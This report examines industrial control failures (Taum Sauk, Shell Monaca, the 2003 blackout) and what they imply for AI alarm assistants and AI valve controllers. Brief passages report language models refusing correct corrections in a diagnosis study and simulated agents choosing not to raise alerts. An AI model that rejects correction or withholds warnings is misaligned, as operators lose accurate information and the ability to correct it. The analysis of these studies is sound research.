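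The safety margin was thin even with accurate sensors. Before 2004, staff checked the water level against a gauge fixed to the wall. The wall and gauge had sunk by about a foot, so when the gauge read 1,596 feet, the water was really at 1,595. The new instruments measured true height, but AmerenUE kept the target of 1,596, which left the full reservoir one foot below the top of the lowest section of wall instead of two. According to FERC, the sensors could vary by 0.58 feet in either direction when working normally.

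The software also recorded which pumps were running and how fast the level was changing, which was enough to detect that something was wrong. But it had no alarm for combinations that made no sense, such as two pumps running while the level fell. FERC thought such an alarm might have led an operator to investigate on the night of 13 December, almost six hours before the breach.

### Backup probes set higher than the wall

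A second system was supposed to stop the pumps if the first failed. It used two metal probes near the top of the reservoir, one slightly above the other. Water completed an electrical circuit when it reached a probe. The probes were independent of the pressure sensors, as a backup should be, and they worked in tests before and after the breach. They failed to protect the reservoir because of where they hung and how the software used their signals.

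In November 2004 the probes hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either could stop the pumps. At the end of that month the lower probe shut down a pump when the level reading was only 1,595.0 feet. The next day an engineer working for AmerenUE added a delay that required a probe to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could stop the pumps. In February 2005 the same engineer changed the logic to require both probes to be wet. The engineer later guessed that this change was meant to match one made to the low-level probes, which had also caused false shutdowns.

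Someone also raised the probes, and investigators never established when or why. By 30 September 2005 the probes hung seven and four inches below the top of the wall beside them. The wall there was a foot higher than at its lowest section, so water could spill over that section before it reached either probe.

| Height in feet | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |
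| 1,597.7 | Estimated peak water level |
| 1,597.67 | Upper probe as found |
| 1,597.4 | Lower probe as found |
| 1,596.99 | Lowest section of the wall |
| 1,596.2 and 1,596.0 | The two probes as first installed |
| 1,594.0 | Reading at which the last pump would stop automatically |
| 1,593.7 | Reading when the operator stopped it |

On 14 December, the water probably covered the lower probe but did not keep the upper one wet for a full minute, so the pump kept running. No alarm sounded because only the upper probe could trigger one.

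The height of the probes mattered most. One pump raises the reservoir by only about three quarters of an inch a minute, so at their original heights either probe would have stopped the last pump, even after the delay, with the water more than eight inches below the lowest section of wall. The logic change made the overflow worse. FERC estimates that if either probe had been enough to stop the pump and the delay had been only ten seconds, the lower probe would have kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. But the overflow would already have begun, because that probe hung almost five inches above the lowest section.

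Investigators also found that two letters were missing from a name in the software for one of the pumps, so that pump would not have responded to the probes. This made no difference because the pump had already shut down. AmerenUE had no formal procedure for approving or testing changes to this software, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

### What staff knew, and why nobody saw the water

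AmerenUE's staff had known for weeks that the readings were wrong. On 25 September, wind from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall, and one e-mail compared the overflow to Niagara Falls. Two days later the plant superintendent and a colleague noticed wet patches on the wall, climbed onto their vehicle to look over it, and found the water within four inches of the top. The controls showed 1,596 feet. Staff excluded one sensor that disagreed with the others and added 0.4 feet to the average of the rest.

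In early October staff found the pipe bent and realised that this made the readings too low. On 7 October they lowered the automatic limit for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal e-mail. The logic could now tolerate an error of about three feet instead of about one. But the pipe remained loose, so the error could still grow beyond that.

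Another e-mail that day came close to identifying the problem with the backup. Its writer noted that the lower probe hung seven inches below the top of the wall, and wondered why it had not responded on 27 September, when the water was only four inches below the top. The two measurements probably came from different parts of the wall. Four inches below the top of the lowest section is about 1,596.7 feet, and the probe was at 1,597.4 feet, higher than some of the wall, so the water would not have reached it. Hendron and colleagues counted 33 wall sections with tops lower than the upper probe.

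Managers kept the plant running. A vice-president says in the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* that they believed the temporary fixes were enough. However, ENN's *Ameren to Pay Largest Fine in FERC History for Missouri Reservoir Collapse* reports that FERC's investigation found the company avoided repairs and a shutdown because of the cost.

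Nobody was at the reservoir when it overflowed. Operators at another hydroelectric plant, at the Lake of the Ozarks, started and stopped the pumps remotely, on instructions from St Louis. Their screens showed the average reading from the same displaced sensors. All but one of the operators Hendron and colleagues interviewed said they had never seen anything unusual on the graphs. After the October changes, staff compared the reading with the actual water level only once a week.

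Water ran over the wall for about 8 minutes according to Hendron and colleagues' analysis of the level record, or 21 minutes according to FERC's calculation from the volume pumped. The remote operator noted abnormal readings at 05:38, more than 20 minutes after the dam broke. Three minutes later, an emergency dispatcher received a call about water on a nearby road.

### The flood, the penalties and the remedies

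The breach released more than a billion gallons, about four million cubic metres. The flow peaked at 273,000 cubic feet per second, nine times the figure in the plant's emergency plan. The water destroyed a house in the state park below, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006) records that all five residents, three of them children, were injured.

Under that agreement AmerenUE paid a civil penalty of $10 million and put another $5 million into projects near the plant, without admitting or denying the alleged violations. FERC's largest previous fine had been $500,000. In November 2007 Ameren, the parent company, announced a settlement with the state of Missouri worth up to $177.35 million.

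AmerenUE never made the repair that would have dealt with the sensors. It had designed a stiffer mounting by 25 October 2005 and had the parts by 23 November, but it could not schedule a diver and postponed the work until spring. It had also planned an extra probe at 1,595.83 feet to check the sensors. The water passed that height about 17 minutes before it reached the lowest section of wall, so the probe could have revealed the error in time for someone to act.

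The remedies in the settlement mostly concerned decisions. AmerenUE had to appoint a chief dam safety engineer, who must approve every change to a dam's control system or critical operating procedures in advance and can order a plant shutdown. The approval rule would have covered the longer delay and the requirement for two wet probes, and the engineer could have shut the plant until a diver fixed the pipe. These powers only help if the engineer is willing to use them. The Southeast Missourian reports that the first person in the post was among at least ten employees who received an e-mail on 7 October warning that the broken gauges could cause an overflow.

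Rebuilding the dam could limit the damage from a future mistake, though it addressed neither the sensors nor the decision. Water Power Magazine reported plans to replace the loose rock, which had washed away easily, with roller-compacted concrete. Pumps had also overfilled a reservoir of similar age at Cabin Creek in Colorado, but its dam was made of cleaner, compacted rock and held. Hendron and colleagues considered the missing spillway even more important. A spillway large enough to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the breach even with the sensors loose, the probes too high and the pumps running.

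## The wrong valve at Shell's Monaca plant in 2025

At Taum Sauk, the operator and the software both relied on a wrong reading. On 4 June 2025, an engineer at Shell's chemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, selected the wrong valve on a screen. About six minutes later, a furnace exploded, although an alarm had correctly identified the moving valve.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which cannot issue fines, released its final report on 16 September 2026. The board's summary page, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), gives Shell's estimate of $95 million in property damage. Marcellus Drilling News' *Shell Cracker Blast* (2026) gives the same six-minute interval and reports no injuries.

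Accounts differ on the time of the explosion and the amount of ethylene released. The Board's page and the state environment department's *Emergency Response Incident Report* give the time as 2:19 p.m., while *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), an account of the final report, gives 2:21. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) describes the release as more than 5,000 pounds of ethylene. According to gHale, the estimate of 5,100 pounds (2.3 tonnes) also includes combustion products, so the amount of ethylene was smaller.

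### How gas flowed back into the furnace

The plant turns ethane, a component of natural gas, into ethylene, the raw material for many plastics. Ethane passes through tubes in a furnace, where burners heat it until its molecules break apart, or "crack". The cracked gas then goes to a quench tower, which cools it.

Cracking also produces solid carbon, called coke. A large vertical pipe called a coke trap catches the coke. Shell had not cleaned the traps on any of its seven furnaces since the plant opened in 2022. To clean the trap on Furnace 5, staff closed two motor-operated valves in series on the line between the furnace and the quench tower. Either valve, while closed, could keep the tower's gas out of the furnace.

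On 4 June, Shell was returning the furnace to operation. Pilot flames were already burning in the firebox, the chamber where the burners heat the tubes. The engineer's task was to open the valve on the tower side. The danger depended on the positions of both valves:

| Furnace-side valve | Tower-side valve | What it meant on 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | The furnace was isolated twice over |
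| Closed | Open | The intended result; gas still could not reach the furnace |
| Open | Closed | The result of the wrong selection; gas still could not reach the furnace |
| Open | Open | Gas could flow back to the lit pilots |

Both valves ended up open. Four other furnaces were producing cracked gas, but Furnace 5 was producing none that could push against it, so gas from the tower flowed backwards through the two valves and into the firebox. Many ethane furnaces have a line that carries loosened coke from the outlet pipe into the firebox to burn, which would explain how the gas reached the flames.

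Frazier reports that more than 600 pounds of gas built up in the furnace. Averaged over six minutes, that is more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) a minute. The actual flow must have been faster, because no gas could pass until the second valve began to open. The pilots then lit the gas, and the explosion ruptured a wall of the firebox.

### What the screen showed

The person at the screen was a process control engineer, a specialist in the plant's control software, who had never done this task before. The safety instrumented system's screen put three nearly identical valves on one logic diagram, with tags that differed only in the last digit. It also had no confirmation step, according to gHale.

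Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog post about the Board's report, describes the mistake in more detail. The tags ended in 511, 512 and 513. The furnace-side valve was near the top of the diagram and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer entered the system's debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, and the engineer then opened the furnace-side valve by mistake.

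An alarm went off as that valve began to move. The alarm's description differed from the one for the tower-side valve only in the last digit. Operators were expecting a valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. The tower-side valve later opened as well.

### What could have stopped it in six minutes

The explosion would have been easiest to prevent at the time of the alarm. The tower-side valve was still closed, so no gas was flowing and nobody needed to act quickly. If someone had read the last digit of the tag, staff could have left that valve shut while they closed the other one.

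Once both valves were open, people had less than six minutes to notice the backflow, work out its cause and close a valve. In its hazard analysis, Shell had relied on operators responding to a high-methane alarm, but Bureaucracy Times reports that the alarm was suppressed that day. Even with a working alarm, HSE's one-in-ten chance of operator failure would have applied.

Automatic logic would not have needed anyone to notice the mistake. One simple rule would have been enough: refuse any command to open the tower-side valve while the furnace-side valve is open and the furnace is not ready for gas. The system could have applied this rule in a fraction of a second, before any gas moved. Logic that closed a valve only after detecting backflow would have had to finish closing it before enough gas built up to explode.

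### Why a person's mistake belongs here

The explosion was not strictly a decision integrity failure, because a person chose the valve. The same was true of the setpoint at Oldsmar, if the staff-error account is right. But the commands at Monaca met the other conditions. They came from someone Shell had assigned to the job, nobody altered them on the way, and the valves moved as commanded, so there was no sign of intrusion for a security monitor to flag.

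Opening the furnace-side valve changed the true state x, which removed "open the tower-side valve" from A(x), the set of acceptable actions. The engineer had meant to send that command from the start, and it let the gas through. Selecting the wrong valve did no damage by itself, though an owner who requires double isolation at that stage would also count it as a failure.

The plant's measurements were good enough to reveal the mistake. At Taum Sauk, y differed from x by four feet, but at Monaca y included an alarm with the correct tag, which people misread. A check that compared the moving valve's tag with the tag in the work plan would have found the mismatch.

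The valves would have responded the same way to any source with the engineer's access, including an AI agent, but that access was unusually wide. According to Bureaucracy Times, the task required a process control engineer to override the safety system. An AI controller that can only write setpoints in the ordinary control system could not have sent these commands, but an agent with a tool for the safety system's debug mode could have.

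The accident doesn't show how often an AI controller would make such a mistake, or whether an AI would have caught the engineer's error. Software normally addresses a valve by its tag, so a screen that jumps to the top would not mislead it, but it could still use a tag list with one wrong digit or an outdated record of which valves were open. The accident is a reason for caution about human approval of AI actions, since a person who approves "open 511" has to notice the same digit that the operators missed.

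### Eleven safeguards that depended on people

Safety engineers distinguish between administrative and engineered controls. An administrative (or procedural) control works only if people do what they should, such as follow a checklist. An engineered control is built into the equipment or its logic and acts without anyone having to remember it. An alarm is an administrative control, even though a machine sets it off, because it changes nothing in the plant until somebody responds.

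Shell believed that 11 controls would prevent this explosion. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* and gHale both report that all 11 were administrative. The table sorts the main safeguards from accounts of the investigation. Those in the first group may not each be a separate item among Shell's 11.

| Safeguard | What happened on 4 June |
|---|---|
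| **Depended on people** | |
| Start-up procedure | Staff were not using the one that the hazard analysis had assumed |
| Response to the high-methane alarm | The alarm was in a suppressed state |
| Response to the valve-movement alarm | Operators acknowledged it without correcting the error |
| Training and knowledge of Shell's rules | Staff lacked adequate training and did not know the rules for this operation |
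| **Would have acted without a person's judgement** | |
| Interlock with keys that release valves only in the right order | Shell had not implemented it for a furnace isolated by both valves |
| Automatic closing of the furnace-side valve on signs of backflow | Shell had not implemented it for this state either |
| Logic that blocks the tower-side valve if the furnace-side valve is open | Shell added it after the explosion |

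The eleven safeguards were not independent of each other. An engineer who is new to the task and has not learned the rules may defeat several of them at once, and so may a crew that expects a valve to open. If the safeguards had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all eleven would have failed together once in 100 billion attempts. Layer of protection analysis, a method for estimating accident risk, gives separate credit only to independent safeguards.

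Shell's record with the operation was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. According to Bureaucracy Times, the company had isolated a furnace in essentially this way and returned it to service 19 times without an explosion. But an operation that goes wrong one time in 20 has a 38% chance of succeeding 19 times in a row (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38). This calculation assumes that every attempt is alike, and on 4 June the engineer was new to the job. A short run of successful trials is weaker evidence than it looks for an AI controller too.

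Engineered controls can also fail, and they need maintenance. *Some short-cuts may cut lives short* (2024), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), recommends using both kinds of control because human error is always possible. At Monaca, an engineered control would have been the only one that did not depend on the same people.

### What Shell knew beforehand

Shell had already identified the hazard in its process hazard analyses, in which a team works through what could go wrong in each part of a plant. If an isolation valve was open during coke removal, cracked gas could flow back and cause a fatal explosion.

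The team nevertheless concluded that engineered controls would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction" they offered, as quoted by Bureaucracy Times. That judgement depended on how likely the team thought the accident was with the existing safeguards. The analysis relied on two, the response to the methane alarm and the start-up procedure, and neither was working as assumed on 4 June. If the team had expected each to stop nine accidents in ten, the explosion would have been 100 times as likely without them as the team thought, and an engineered control would have been worth far more.

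Shell licensed the furnace design from a company in the Linde group, which had already provided suitable protection against backflow through a control panel beside the furnace. gHale reports that Shell had not set up this panel for use when staff reopened the two isolation valves. Staff had to use the safety system's logic screen instead.

Shell also did not treat the operation as a start-up or an abnormal situation, so it kept no exclusion zone around the furnace. Fifteen employees had to evacuate, and rescuers freed a contractor from a lift next to Furnace 5. It was partly luck that no one was injured with people that close.

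### What the Board recommended and what Shell changed

The Board named the inadvertent opening of both valves as the cause of the explosion and listed the choice of engineer, the administrative controls and the screen as contributing factors. Two of its own staff, Mackenzie and Holmstrom (2008), had taken a stronger position years earlier in *Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery*. They argue that human error is a symptom of underlying problems and not a cause at all, and that changing operators' behaviour will not prevent major accidents. Better training might well have helped at Monaca, but someone could still have issued the same two commands by mistake.

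The Board's chairman, Steve Owens, emphasised experienced staff and an easily understood control system, but neither of the Board's two formal recommendations to Shell mentions training or screens. The first is to review the ethylene unit's hazard analysis for dangers that only administrative controls address. Where such a danger could kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage, Shell should add an engineered control or adopt an inherently safer design, which removes or reduces the hazard itself. The second is to install and maintain an engineered control that prevents backflow into a furnace "during all modes of furnace operation".

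OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, issued three citations and proposed a penalty of $26,480. The citations covered weaknesses in the hazard analysis, too little attention to human factors, and the lack of clear procedures for returning the valves to normal operation.

Shell repaired the furnace and returned it to service seven months after the explosion. Bureaucracy Times reports that operations staff now have a new step-by-step procedure and can move the valves from a local control panel without an engineer overriding the safety system. New logic also keeps the tower-side valve shut if someone has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake, which would have stopped the sequence of 4 June. To meet the Board's second recommendation, Shell also needs to protect against the valves opening in the opposite order and against every other mode in which gas could flow back.

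## Missed and false alerts, from the 2003 blackout to AI alarm assistants

At Monaca, people misread an alarm. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarms at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, and its control room staff carried on as if nothing was wrong. About two hours later, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived.

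Sounding an alert and staying silent both count as actions, because each affects what people do next. After a missed alert, operators do nothing while a fault grows. A false alert sends someone to check working equipment, and after enough false alerts people may stop checking.

### FirstEnergy's silent afternoon

FirstEnergy's operators relied on an energy management system, software that collects and displays readings from lines and power stations and sounds an alarm when a line disconnects or a value passes its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence of events.

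| Time | On the network | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about that line; FirstEnergy has no record of the event |
| 14:41 | | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
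| 14:54 | | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | IT staff restart the first server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells IT staff "we've got something seriously sick" |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and failures begin to spread beyond Ohio | |

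All three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and Harding–Chamberlin was at only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The measurements were mostly sound. The rest of the system kept collecting valid readings and sending them to AEP and to MISO, the regional grid coordinator. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the dead lines by paging through their displays, but they didn't know they needed to. While both servers were down, a display could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last value they had received.

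The operators trusted the absence of alarms more than the phone calls. When AEP rang again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier disconnection, FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm there was no sign of trouble. MISO did receive a signal when Harding–Chamberlin failed, but its screens showed a change in a circuit breaker without naming the line, and staff found the entry that evening. MISO's tool for predicting overloads was not working for most of the afternoon because an analyst had switched off its automatic timer to fix a fault and forgotten to switch it back on. Staff noticed this at about 14:40, but the tool gave no valid result until 15:41 because its model did not reflect the failure of a line in southern Ohio at 14:02.

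### The software fault

Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, took about eight weeks to find the fault. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two parts of the program gained write access to the same block of data at the same moment. This fault, known as a race condition, corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The engineers could reproduce it only by slowing the system down, because it depended on events coinciding within milliseconds.

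Unprocessed readings then piled up behind the stalled program. When the backup server took over, it received the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. The second server therefore gave no real protection against this fault, much like a second safeguard that shares a level sensor with the first.

A GE manager told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault that occurred on average once in a million hours would still have a 5% chance of not appearing in three million (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). GE had more than 100 customers for the system, who together would run it for nearly 900,000 hours a year, so a fault that rare could occur at one of them about once a year.

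### How much the alarms contributed

The task force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy did not understand how weak its network was, its operators did not know what was happening that afternoon, it had not cut back its trees, and the regional coordinators gave too little help. The alarm failure belongs to the second group. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American electricity industry's reliability council, explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organisations.

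Working alarms would have given the operators an hour to act between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05 and the loss of Sammis–Star. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within that hour, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, could have prevented the wider blackout. But the company had no automatic scheme for doing this, had not trained its operators for such an emergency, and did not routinely calculate what the next line failure would do, so the operators might not have cut the demand even with working alarms.

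This was an availability failure under the test used for the dry pump, because the alarm program's silence did not result from a decision it made. It was unusual because the program was still running. When the servers failed, they automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. After the restart, diagnostics showed every process running, and the IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The system also had no alarm to signal that its own alarms had failed.

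### How an AI alarm assistant works

Newer tools are meant to warn operators before a reading reaches its alarm limit. Honeywell (2026) began selling its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 after pilots with Chevron, TotalEnergies and others. The company says the assistant uses language models to analyse the plant's data in real time, using knowledge collected at that site.

Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) describes the tool from the operator's side. The software looks for patterns in the data that suggest a coming event and shows its predictions for the next few hours on a timeline. If an alarm occurs, the software searches the plant's history for a similar pattern of alarms and lists what operators did to resolve it. The operator can start a suggested action with one click, and the assistant logs the result.

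Any tool of this kind needs a threshold for how strong a pattern must be to trigger a warning. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alerts. The plant's history also limits what the search can find, and FirstEnergy's staff said their alarms had never failed in that way before.

In the pilots, warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. In an earlier statement, Honeywell (2025) reported 12 minutes for the five events forecast in one unit at the Port Arthur refinery and called the results preliminary. Neither statement gives the number of missed events or false alerts. The assistant could have forecast five out of five events or five out of fifty, with no false alerts or hundreds. An average also hides the shortest warnings, which are most likely to leave an operator too little time.

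Successful warnings are hard to count. If an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm, or there may never have been one coming. A plant could find out how often the warnings are right by first running the assistant with its warnings hidden from operators, then comparing those warnings with the alarms that occurred.

### Independent tests on a simulated plant

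Researchers have published performance figures for similar methods, though not for Honeywell's product. Most of the figures come from tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 computer model of a chemical plant with 20 predefined faults. These tests measure whether a method can detect or identify a fault that has already begun, which should be easier than forecasting one.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model received numerical summaries of 150 simulated runs and had to classify each run as normal or as one of five faults, with 25 runs per category. The models then classified the runs again with the answer from a specialist tool, a simple statistical model trained on other runs.

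| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone, on average | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always picking the right answer if either source had it | 92.8% |

The language models would have done better on average by copying the specialist. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model was wrong at first, and in 140 of those the model still gave a wrong answer after seeing the correct one. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of them but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help.

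The specialist scored 83.3% overall but raised false alarms in 14 of the 25 normal runs, which accounted for 14 of its 25 mistakes. Kim found that the language models often rejected these false alarms, so a language model checking such a tool's output might reduce false alerts while missing more real faults. Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, so other tools may do better.

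Scores also depend on which faults a study includes. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared five detectors that had learned what normal operation looks like. Their abstract reports a detection rate of 80 to 100% for the best one, a set of linear models that each predict one reading from the others. But their detailed results show accuracy of only 65 to 70% on five of the 17 faults listed, and they publish no false alarm rates. The list leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, which *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) says are widely regarded as undetectable. This second study included all 20 faults and averaged about 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

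Results from a simulator may not carry over to a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on the same kind of simulator and on data from a working sodium facility, with the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%. At the second of four severity levels, the older statistical methods caught every case of six of the seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks had the lowest rates. The disturbances imitated attacks, so these rates do not measure decision integrity risk in the narrow sense. However, Blakely also cites earlier work by Hartung and colleagues, who tested 30 methods on ordinary faults and found much lower scores on two pilot plants than researchers usually publish for the simulator.

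### Why only one alert in twelve may be real

In Kim's test, five out of six runs contained a fault, but almost every hour in a real plant is normal, so false alerts matter far more there.

Suppose a tool checks a unit once an hour, and one check in 1,000 coincides with the early signs of a real event. The tool detects 90% of real events and raises a false alert in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, it will on average produce 0.9 real alerts and 10 false ones. With p for the share of checks that coincide with a real event, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

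pD / (pD + (1 − p)F) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%

Better detection barely helps. A tool that caught every event would raise the share only to 9%. Fewer false alarms help much more:

| False alarm rate | False alerts in 1,000 hours | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

A tool whose alerts are mostly false can still be worth having. If each check costs $500 and a missed event costs $100,000, investigating the 11 alerts costs about $5,400 and saves $90,000 on average. This works only if operators investigate every alert, even after eleven false ones.

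### Alarm load

Eleven alerts in six weeks would not overload anyone. The magazine Chemical Engineering reports that the main alarm guides, including the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, put the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 new alarms an hour. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists 18 an hour as the point at which a plant should act.

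But an hourly check is too slow for the warnings that Honeywell describes. If the signs of trouble appear only ten minutes before an alarm, a check once an hour will catch at most one event in six. Suppose instead that a plant has 100 models, each watching one piece of equipment every five minutes. With the same 1% false alarm rate, they would raise

100 × 12 × 0.01 = 12 false alerts an hour

This uses up the whole allowance before a single ordinary alarm sounds. Software that merges repeated alerts would lower the figure.

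Many control rooms can handle few additional alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 operators' consoles that found a median of 1.77 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, or 10.6 an hour. A typical console could therefore take about 1.4 more alarms an hour. The 100 models would stay within that limit only if their false alarm rate were close to 0.1%.

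Averages also understate the problem, because alarms come in bursts. A disturbance pushes many readings away from normal at once, so the models are likely to raise alerts at the same time as the ordinary alarms. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate too high for an operator to manage effectively. According to Chemical Processing, EEMUA's guidance describes more than 20 alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as hard to cope with.

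### How false alerts lead to missed ones

The simplest reason operators miss an alert is that too many arrive at once. The safety consultancy exida warns that operators in an alarm flood lose track of the overall situation and are likely to miss alarms. A correct, timely alert about a failing pump may sit unread below thirty others.

False alerts can also do harm gradually. When 11 out of 12 alerts are false, an operator who dismisses all of them is right 92% of the time, and each dismissal saves a walk to the equipment. People who work with unreliable alarms can develop a habit of dismissing them, which engineers call alarm fatigue. If an operator investigates only half the alerts, a tool that detects 90% of events gives useful warning of 45%. Ignoring alerts is especially dangerous where the plant's owner counts the operator's response as a protection layer.

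Engineers may also weaken a safeguard to stop it from disrupting operations, as one did with the backup probes at Taum Sauk after an unexpected pump shutdown. An owner annoyed by an AI assistant's alerts can similarly weaken it by raising the alert threshold. The owner should work out how many real events the new setting would miss.

### Why silence is harder to notice than a wrong command

A wrong command leaves evidence. The valve at Monaca moved at a recorded time and set off an alarm with its own tag. When an alert fails to sound, however, the log has no entry and the screen looks the same as it does in normal operation.

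In a busy control room, a long silence may mean that the alarm system has failed. Suppose FirstEnergy normally received six alarms an hour, which ABB's *A simple way to know* gives as a rough upper limit for a well-run system. If alarms arrived at random, the chance of none in the 88 minutes from 14:14 to 15:42 would be about one in 6,600 (e⁻⁸·⁸). Real alarms cluster, so long gaps are more common than this, but a timer that restarted at each alarm would have given someone a reason to check the system well before 15:42.

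The same timer would be almost useless for a good AI assistant, because a tool that produces fewer false alerts can be broken for longer before anyone notices. The tool in the hourly example raises 11 alerts in 1,000 hours, so it will stay silent for a whole week about one week in six even when nothing is wrong with it.

An owner can instead test the tool by replaying data from a past event and confirming that a warning reaches the operator's screen. Such a test at FirstEnergy after the 15:08 restart would have shown that the alarms were still frozen because, unlike the server's diagnostics, it would have checked whether warnings reached the screen.

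Replaying old data won't reveal model drift, since the model will still recognise the old event after the plant has changed. It also won't reveal when a working model chooses not to raise an alert in a new situation, as language model agents did in a simulated timber dryer. To find these failures, the owner has to review every real alarm and breakdown and record whether the tool gave a warning beforehand.

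## AI control of valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials

A learned controller has moved two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, without anyone approving each move. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials, part of the ENEOS oil group, took it over in April 2022. Yokogawa, which also built the agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, supplied the controller.

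Nearly all the evidence on how well the AI controller works comes from Yokogawa, the plant's owners, or articles that rely on their statements. Yokogawa and the owners know the column better than anyone else, but they also have good reasons to report success. Their statements give summary results, not the minute-by-minute readings that investigators had at Taum Sauk.

### Two valves that operators moved every 15 minutes

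The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. When the plant heats the mixture, the substances with lower boiling points rise as vapour and the rest stays liquid. Here the boiling points are close together, so small disturbances can affect the separation. Changes in the column's liquid level can make the butadiene less pure, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews of plant staff. ENEOS Materials also wants to use as much waste heat as possible to heat the column, because steam costs money.

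Two valves affect both the level and the heating. More heat boils off more liquid, so the best position for one valve depends on the other. Rain or snow can cool the column suddenly, and the composition of the feed changes from day to day.

A PID loop adjusts one valve in response to one error. In a joint statement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) wrote that PID control works poorly when there are several disturbances at once. Advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict the process and sends setpoints to PID loops, works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large feed changes. Yokogawa was selling an alternative, but the plant's staff also say they had tried both methods on these valves without success.

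Operators therefore set the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave that figure in a talk covered by Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. Sakura said the team deliberately avoided processes that conventional control already handled well.

The AI sends valve openings, not setpoints. No PID loop stands between its choice and the valve.

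### How the algorithm learns from few trials

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Its parent, KDPP, came from robotics, where trials on real machines are slow and expensive. Both algorithms look for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy achieves the highest value:

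V*(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) · τ(s′|s, a) · [r + γ · V*(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π chooses action a in state s, and τ is the probability that the plant then moves to state s′. The reward the agent receives for that step is r, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum covers every possible action and next state.

Because τ is unknown, the agent has to estimate values from experience. Two techniques reduce the number of trials it needs. The first limits how much the policy can change in one update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), so that one unlucky trial cannot undo everything learned so far. The second, the kernel in the name, estimates the value of a new state from similar states the agent has already visited.

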